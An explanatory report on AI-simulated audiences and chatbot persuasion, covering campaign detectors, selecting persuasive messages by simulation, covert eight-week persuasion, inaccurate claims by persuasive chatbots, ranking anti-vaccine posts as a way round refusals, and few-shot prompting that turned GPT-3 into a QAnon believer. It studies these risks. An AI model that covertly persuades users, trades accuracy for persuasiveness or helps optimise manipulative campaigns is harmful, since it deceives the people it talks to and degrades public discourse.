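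In the real data, detectors that relied on surface signs such as identical text worked only on campaigns that showed those signs. A detector that compared the meaning of posts scored 1.00 on the more active campaigns but was much less useful for quieter ones. The same detector scored only 0.61 and 0.58 in two simulation runs, even though the simulated campaign was of a kind it had identified perfectly in the real data. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it would have had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

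The main reason was that the ordinary simulated channels were too alike. They all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, and by the detector's measure a typical one resembled its neighbours about 40 times as much as a typical real channel did. The campaign channels also published more ordinary material in the simulation, which made them harder to spot, but this difference was smaller. Critics of simulated people have found the same lack of variety elsewhere. Because of it, a platform that tested detectors only in a simulation might throw away one that works.

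The simulated campaigns also spread in a way that counting re-shares would have missed. When ordinary channels could see one campaign's posts, they forwarded them only two to five times, but wrote 46 posts of their own repeating its message in one run and 31 in another. They wrote none in runs where the posts never reached them. In both runs, 15 ordinary channels had repeated the message, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them as part of the campaign, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. The numbers are small, but real platforms could plausibly have the same problem, since people who have come to believe a campaign's message will sound like the campaign.

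Such mistakes may also affect some political groups more than others. In the real data, when Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning-based detector to catch 80% of one quiet campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The channels most at risk were those that mostly relay the same sources as each other. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war, though there were only eight. Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using any of these detectors without human review.

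## Could a simulated public be used to plan manipulation of a real one?

In the campaigns simulated by Orlando's and Olejnik's teams, both the campaigners and their audience were language models. Someone running a real campaign could keep only the simulated audience and test messages on it. Political parties already show a few drafts of a leaflet to a focus group and print the one that people like best. A campaigner could instead show each draft to a few thousand simulated voters and send real voters the one that shifts the simulated voters' answers most. The same method could help a health ministry encourage vaccination or an anti-vaccine organisation discourage it.

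Simulating the public's reaction to a policy can also help someone improve the policy or mislead people about it. The German simulation of the combustion-engine phase-out pointed to an objection about the cost to poorer and more remote households. A minister's adviser could use that finding to propose compensation for those households, while an opponent could use it to exaggerate what they stand to lose.

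Choosing a message by simulation isn't manipulation in itself, since the chosen message may be true and relevant. But a ranking based only on effect doesn't measure honesty. If ten of a hundred drafts contain a false claim and false claims work well, one of those ten may rank first even though nobody planned to deceive anyone.

### How much a simulator could add

The benefit depends on how much the messages really differ, how many there are, and how closely their simulated effects follow their real ones. Suppose the simulated and real effects are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow a bell curve and that real effects rise in a straight line with simulated ones, on average. Compared with picking a message at random, picking the one with the largest simulated effect then gains on average:

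gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and real effects, and σ is the standard deviation of the real effects. The last term, m(n), is the average of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

The winning message is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean in the simulation. Because the correlation is imperfect, it is only r × m(n) standard deviations above the mean in reality. Multiplying by σ turns this into percentage points.

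If r is 0.3, σ is 1 percentage point and the campaigner chooses among 100 messages (all invented numbers), the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 2.51, or about 0.75 percentage points. If the chosen message reaches a million people, it changes the answers of about 7,500 more of them than a randomly chosen message would. The table gives the gain in percentage points for other values of r and n, with σ still at 1.

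| Number of messages | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.76 |

A language model can write a thousand drafts as easily as a hundred, but with r at 0.3, the extra drafts raise the gain only from 0.75 to 0.97 points. Tripling r triples the gain, so the simulator's accuracy matters much more than the number of drafts.

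These figures overstate the simulator's benefit because they compare it with choosing at random, which few campaigners do. In the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected, pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so a campaign whose staff forecast well would gain less than the table suggests. Someone with no campaigning experience and nobody to ask would gain more.

### Why the published correlations may not apply

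The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported covers 70 experiments on many subjects. Some treatments changed people's answers a lot and others hardly at all, and a model can score well by distinguishing the strong treatments from the weak ones. A campaigner's hundred drafts all argue for the same thing, so their effects probably differ much less.

The same simulator can therefore have a high r across studies and a low one within a set of similar messages. Suppose real effects have a standard deviation of 3 points across studies, and each simulated effect equals the real one plus a random error. An r of 0.85 then implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the real effects of the hundred drafts have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points and the errors stay the same size, r falls to 0.26. The gain from choosing among the drafts is then 0.26 × 0.5 × 2.51,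 about a third of a point.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) makes the related criticism that most evidence that models can predict experimental results comes from online studies in which people read a text and reported an attitude, or from correlations pooled across many studies. Hewitt and colleagues had already found lower correlations in the megastudies they examined, which are closer to the campaigner's problem.

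The ChangeMyView test by Chen and colleagues is closer still in one respect, because it compared replies to the same post. The best model's agreement with the posters, a kappa of 0.178, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2. This figure may understate how useful the model would be to a campaign, which needs to predict a message's average effect on thousands of people rather than whether it will sway one particular reader. But averaging removes only random error, so it would not correct the models' preference for replies that stay close to the original post.

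Such preferences also undermine the formula, which assumes that the relation between simulated and real effects holds even for the highest scores. A message may score far above the others because it matches the model's preferences rather than people's. The more drafts the campaigner tries, the more likely one is to get the highest score for this reason.

### Harmful messages

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID-19. As Bickley explains, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. Bickley concludes that safeguards may have to cover ranking, optimising and targeting harmful messages as well as writing them.

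Detecting misuse would be difficult, because a request to rank messages doesn't reveal its purpose. A public health team might ask which of fifty rumours is most likely to put parents off vaccination so that it can rebut that one first, and someone choosing a rumour to spread would ask the same question.

The vaccination test also measures only what people say, and those who say they are less willing to be vaccinated may still turn up for their appointments. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* examines actual behaviour, using two completed field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. After training on a pilot of the trial, the models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group. Where the questionnaire had recorded people's attitudes, the models could also reproduce who was likely to be vaccinated. However, the paper warns that imitating behaviour already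 observed is different from predicting how people will respond to an intervention. Campaigns for or against vaccination need to predict responses, because targeting someone who will be vaccinated regardless achieves nothing.

A broader test gives some reason to think that models can predict behaviour outside surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are often subjects of propaganda, were especially difficult to predict. Predicting the outcome of an experiment is also easier than ranking a hundred similar messages.

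The vaccination studies and Hewitt's work all looked back at experiments that other researchers had run. A direct test would have a simulator choose some messages and human experts choose others, then randomly assign the messages to people who had seen neither set. Researchers could run this test safely with messages encouraging people to attend a dental check-up, for example. If the simulator's choices did no better than the experts', the danger of planning manipulation this way would be smaller than the high published correlations suggest.

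### Different messages for different people

A campaigner might also want to send each group the message that works best on it. This helps only if different messages work best on different groups, and a simulation is a poor guide to whether they do. Smith found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A campaigner who relied on them could end up writing five versions of a message when one would have worked about as well on everybody.

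Tailoring messages to individuals requires even more accuracy. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested how well agents given personas could predict Serbian participants' reactions to social media posts. The agents scored 0.29 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If people liked half of the posts and the agents predicted likes for half of them, this score would mean that about 65% of the predictions were right.

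The researchers are more worried by how easy this was. Setting up the agents took no training data and little technical skill, and they argue that thousands of agents together could have consequences even if each prediction is unreliable. This is plausible for an operation that only has to be right slightly more often than chance across a large population. But adding agents doesn't remove errors they all share, such as the bias towards positive reactions the study found. People can also like a post without being persuaded by it.

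### Testing on real people

Campaigners can avoid most of these problems by testing messages on the public. Anyone who buys online advertisements can show different versions to different users and keep the one that gets the best response. Companies do this constantly, and it requires no theory of how people think.

The formula for the gain also applies to live tests. Here r is below 1 only because each message reaches a limited number of people, so that luck affects the results. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide about evenly, testing each message on k people gives:

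r = σ ÷ √(σ² + 2,500 ÷ k)

With σ at 1 point and 1,000 people per message, r is 0.53, and choosing the best of 100 messages gains about 1.3 points. In this example, a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 picks messages about as well as a test on 250 real people per message, or 25,000 people for all 100. That is a large sample for an academic study, but not for an advertiser on a large platform.

Live tests also become more accurate as more people take part, whereas simulating more people soon stops helping because the remaining errors come from the model. Clicks and shares, the easiest responses to measure on a platform, can be misleading too, but a campaigner who wants to know about beliefs can add a short survey.

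A simulator might be most useful for deciding what to test live. Suppose a campaigner uses a simulator with an r of 0.3 to narrow 1,000 drafts down to 20, then tests each of the 20 on 1,000 people. The final choice would be about 1.7 points better than an average draft. Testing 20 randomly chosen drafts the same way would gain about 1.0 point, so the simulator would add about 0.7 points, provided that r is 0.3 for those drafts.

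### When live testing is difficult

A live test can expose a campaign because the intended audience sees the messages, the platform keeps records, and a journalist or researcher may notice. A simulation on a private computer reveals nothing to outsiders. It doesn't require a commercial chatbot, whose provider might detect the misuse, because Hewitt and colleagues also obtained high correlations from open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

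The US Special Operations Command, whose work includes military propaganda, has sought technology for such rehearsals, according to a wish list reported by The Intercept (2025). The command wanted to test campaigns on "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups" and asked for "comprehensive models of entire societies" for trying out different scenarios. The Intercept reported that the wider request was for technology closely matching capabilities reported in China, with software that reads large volumes of online discussion to persuade a population or an individual. The wish list doesn't establish whether the command has this technology or whether the replicas would behave like the people they represent.

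Speed is another possible advantage. After an assassination or a bank failure, a campaigner may have only a few hours before people settle on an explanation, but could use a simulator to compare several false ones in that time. However, Bickley lists fast-moving events and emerging issues among the cases where simulated respondents may differ most from real ones, because a model draws on patterns in its training data. That data may cover how people reacted to earlier bank failures but not what they have heard about this one.

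A planner can't hold a trial run of a one-off event such as a referendum or a military invasion. A simulation can repeat the event a thousand times, but someone has to specify the circumstances. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of discussion on platforms such as Weibo, a Chinese social network. It generates who takes part and what they write, but the researchers have to supply the outside events. If the planner doesn't anticipate a scandal on the eve of the vote, none of the runs will include it.

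That simulator was also less accurate when the participants in a discussion weren't known in advance. With Qwen2.5-3B as the underlying model, the measured gap between the simulated and real distributions was 1.00 when the simulator drew on a pool of users specific to the event, and 1.50 when it drew on an external pool. Someone planning months ahead would usually have to use an external pool.

When simulations of a unique event disagree, planners also have no way to check which one is right. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that small changes in the format of personas and the wording of a game's instructions moved cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points. The change that had this effect on one leading model moved another model's rate by 1 point. A researcher who gets such results can run another experiment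 with people, but the planner of a one-off operation has to choose a version without that test.

Groups that outsiders can't easily reach present a similar difficulty. A foreign government can't readily survey another country's soldiers or members of a closed religious community, so a simulation may be its only way to rehearse manipulating them. But the models contain little information about these groups. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that models overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young and politically liberal people in Western, rich and democratic countries. Bickley reports that even within the United States, Hewitt's team found some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

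Simulation is therefore least reliable for some of the tasks where live testing is hardest. The main exception is when live testing is hard because the operation must stay secret, which can be true whoever the audience is. An operation aimed at ordinary American voters, for example, could rehearse privately using models trained on an enormous amount of text about those voters. Even then, it couldn't know whether its simulator was accurate for its own messages without testing some of them on people.

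### Simulated audiences for sale

Campaigners can buy access to a simulated public from companies instead of building one. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) describe a growing market in "synthetic audiences", used mostly for quick questions about marketing and design. Many of these products use proprietary agents that customers can't inspect, and give customers little help in checking the agents against human data or estimating the uncertainty of their answers. Luo and colleagues regard using these products as closer to making one-off predictions than to applying a scientific method.

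A company that uses such a service to choose the colour of a cereal box risks losing some sales. The risks are greater when polling firms or governments use simulated answers in place of public opinion, a practice that Bickley says is increasingly discussed. A Stanford University article (2025) also reports concern about companies using language models to predict which products people will prefer, as well as Hewitt's concern about poorly validated uses.

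Poor accuracy makes these services less useful for planning manipulation, but a campaigner could still present simulated answers as a real poll, hoping that people will join what looks like a majority. The simulation would only have to produce a believable number, and Smith found that synthetic samples portray some answers as nearly universal when real opinion is more mixed. Someone who bought such a figure from a company could publish it in good faith and still mislead readers.

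### Simulation for social control

A government may be able to control a group without persuading it if it can predict where people will go, whom they will turn to for help and what will make them leave. Luo and colleagues illustrate the danger with two pairs of examples in which the same simulation is used for opposite purposes.

One simulation models the people attending a large event. Organisers could use it to find weak points in an evacuation plan, and an attacker could use it to work out how to cause as much disruption and harm as possible.

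The other simulates how immigrants in a country behave. A government could test how different kinds of support would affect their employment, education, housing or access to healthcare. A government hostile to immigrants could use the same model to see how they would respond to different enforcement operations and find the most effective way to deport them. It could also cite the model's forecasts to justify harsher border controls, or unequal treatment of people from certain national, ethnic or religious groups.

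These cases are all hypothetical, but they show why designers can't make a simulator safe just by making it accurate. A more accurate model of where frightened people run would help the attacker as well as the organisers. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of power between the institution that uses a simulation and the people it represents. When a government simulates immigrants, the immigrants usually have no say in which questions it asks and may never learn that the simulation exists.

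An inaccurate simulation can also serve social control. A minister who wants to justify raids can use a forecast that sounds scientific, even if the model behind it is too inaccurate to help an enforcement agency find the people it is looking for. Luo and colleagues warn that discrimination is harder to challenge when it appears to come from a neutral method. The forecast may also be hard to disprove, because the historical records that could test it are partly a product of discriminatory policy. For example, if police have searched one neighbourhood far more often than others, their records will show more offences there, and a simulation that predicts more offences there will seem correct.

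Luo and colleagues respond by proposing conditions for using simulations in policy, including that affected communities help design them. They expect governments to adopt the technology slowly, partly because elected politicians fear being blamed for decisions they can't explain. Politicians have less reason to be cautious about a simulation the public never hears of, so this restraint would be weakest in covert police or military work.

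## How far can AI agents change what real people believe?

A few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's political opinions, and part of the shift can last for months. In everyday use, the effect has so far been much smaller. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to an influencer agent, usually a chatbot, and ask their opinions before and after.

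### One conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the side they argued for. A shift of that size would take someone from 40 to just over 49, still below the midpoint. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

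Voters choosing a president can be harder to persuade. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

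*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after a month. It also reports shifts of 10 points or more in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. These shifts may have been larger because most Americans had heard about Trump for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics.

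### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg's team varied the chatbots to see what made them more effective. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
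| Selecting the most promising reply (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

In a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This is much like choosing among drafts with a simulated audience, though the second model had been trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. The method raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone with modest resources could build a highly persuasive chatbot without the safeguards of a commercial one.

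The ordinary training a developer gives a model also affects how persuasive it is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. That difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The evidence on training models to imitate persuasive writing is mixed. Hackenburg's team trained models on successful conversations and found no measurable benefit. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit in an experiment where 835 people read texts on ten political questions. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, though further training on which arguments had worked best added nothing. The model had just learned to imitate conspiracy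 websites, however, which may have left it more room to improve. GPT-4's texts in the same experiment had no more effect than neutral ones.

Much of chatbots' persuasiveness seems to come from factual claims. Hackenburg's team tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, and found that instructing the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Lin's team found that chatbots became far less persuasive when they were prevented from using facts.

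Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average chatbot. If each claim really adds 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for about 5 points of its 6.5-point advantage over the average chatbot.

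### Does it help to know the person?

Information about the participant added only 0.4 points in Hackenburg's experiments, but a well-known earlier study seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

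With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who lacked it. The study's best-known figure, calculated from these odds, is that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties (1.812 ÷ 2.812). In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

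The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so we can't tell from this study whether personalisation helped. Hackenburg's much larger sample suggests that it helps, but only slightly.

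### Persuasion and accuracy

Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Language models rated 81% of the claims in Hackenburg's experiments as accurate, and their ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

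An estimated 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot. The combination also makes four times as many claims, so someone talking to it would hear nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg's team told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. He also points out that accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. A rule against false statements would therefore make these chatbots more accurate, but perhaps not much less persuasive.

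People are poor at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In all three countries that Lin's team studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

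### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is approximately:

g = (average result for AI − average result for humans) ÷ standard deviation of the results

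The average effect was g = 0.02 (p = .530), which means no detectable difference. However, about 76% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average could hide situations where one side clearly does better.

The evidence was also dated by the time the analysis appeared, because the researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Seven of their 12 results came from single written messages, although chatbots are most persuasive in conversation. Five of the 12 came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

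*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every chatbot tested changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The comparison favoured the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and viewers couldn't ask questions.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a much better chance. People and chatbots typed to participants in the same format, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare.

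| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The chatbots' lead disappeared only when the researchers made a chatbot write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, to match the debaters. Without these limits, it sent an average of 294 words in less than a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 with them.

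AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from better arguments. In the debates by Salvi's team, GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which may explain why it did not clearly beat humans unless it had personal information. A spoken conversation might also reduce the advantage, because people can't listen to 294 words in a second.

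The chatbots also persuaded people to donate money. After talking to either a chatbot or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

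### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in these experiments gave the chatbot their attention partly because researchers were paying them. People in the 2025 *Science* study could have left after two exchanges without losing money, but they stayed for seven on average. Still, the researchers had chosen the topic and started the conversation. Covert persuasion in ordinary life is hard to study ethically, as the reaction to a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit showed.

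Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday conditions. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For the first four weeks, they rewarded participants for completing weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking political claims. For the next eight weeks, participants chose what to discuss, though the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. In that period, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

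The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. To estimate the effect on people it did reach, the researchers divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received its arguments:

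0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open chat, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation versus 212 in the open chat.

Fading probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had seen the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, it would have fallen from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15 after a month. Among people who could have heard the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, but this comparison is less reliable because the groups were not random.

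Competing messages could weaken persuasion further. In most of these experiments, participants received messages only from the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. People also seldom raise elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

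Disclosure may instead have led Lin's experiments to understate the danger. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and people who didn't know might be less guarded. But hiding the attempt isn't easy. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to keep using it.

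### What if the agent keeps coming back?

A human canvasser can't afford to visit the same voter every week, but an agent can return at almost no cost. Repetition might therefore make up for fading. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of any accumulated shift survives to the next month. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation approaches:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

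About 6.7 points would remain just before the next conversation. The real figure could be higher, because about a seventh of the effect in the 2026 experiments lasted five to ten months, far more than a 60% monthly loss would leave. It could also be much lower, because the tenth conversation might repeat arguments the person has already rejected.

The results from Velez and colleagues offer little support for the idea that persuasion accumulates over repeated conversations. Opinions showed no clear trend over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues also divided participants into thirds by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

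However, even the top third averaged only 1.87 persuasive conversations in eight weeks. The experiment is evidence that occasional hints have little effect, but it hardly tests an agent that argues at length every week. Such an agent would also need people willing to keep talking to it. A company whose chatbot kept returning to politics would risk losing users, but the operator of a fake account on a social network would lose less if some people stopped replying.

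### Teaching people to resist

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing or another political issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, without measurably lowering general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

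The 48% figure depends on how the researchers combined their results. They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.06 points, about a quarter of the estimated 8.42-point change among people who received no warning. The warning helped by either calculation, but "half" may overstate how much.

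Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more elaborate protection called LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate good answers and choose between replies, and along the way they see how a model can learn to manipulate. Of 274 American participants, 141 took the tutorial and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without a good reason, or recommended particular hotels.

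The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). If half of the people who watched the video gave in, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have done so. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 26% to 49%. Because the result is so uncertain, it needs to be repeated in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

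The experiment also measured payments and hotel choices rather than political beliefs. Participants met the chatbot shortly after the tutorial, so we can't tell whether the protection lasts. People who took the tutorial were less likely to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for Save the Children. Making people refuse honest requests along with dishonest ones is a drawback, but each scenario had too few participants to show how large it is.

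## Do AI agents radicalise or indoctrinate real people?

Moving someone a few points on a political question is much less than radicalising them. No ethical experiment can try to turn people towards violence, so nobody has measured directly whether an AI agent can do it. Researchers instead examine the extremist text that models can write, how constant agreement affects people's opinions, and individual cases. They also run experiments that change people's milder beliefs, and correct any false ones afterwards. Some studies use simulated people as targets, as Seckin and colleagues did, but the simulated people in that study may only have been agreeing with their partner.

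### Extremist text

The earliest evidence concerns what models can write. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had developed that year. Their research centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to get the previous model, GPT-2, to imitate the manifestos of white supremacist killers, but GPT-3 needed only a few examples in its instructions.

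When the researchers asked GPT-3 about the QAnon conspiracy theory without giving it examples, it answered that there was no evidence that the theory's anonymous author was a military intelligence official. After they added three questions with answers written from a believer's point of view, it answered the same question by saying that the author was a high-level government insider. GPT-3 also wrote threads imitating those on a neo-Nazi forum, with several invented users talking to one another.

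McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that, without safeguards, extremists would probably be able to use such a model efficiently. But they judged the text themselves and didn't test its effect on readers. Extremists already had plenty of manifestos written by people, so making text easier to produce matters only if a shortage of it limited them. The imitation threads may be the more worrying result, because some people go to extremist forums for company, and a model could make an empty forum look busy.

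Extremists have since started using these tools. In 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremist material online, reported finding more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist circles. This is good evidence that extremists are experimenting with AI, but it doesn't show whether the content persuaded anyone.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

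Experiments on conspiracy theories provide much better evidence about belief. Some extremist movements are built around a conspiracy theory, although believing one isn't the same as being radicalised.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their evidence and told to argue against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

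Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not measurably recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to how they saw the world.

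These figures come from the original version of the study, which contained errors. *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan explains in a summary for the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging computer code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, so the main finding stands even if some detailed figures have changed.

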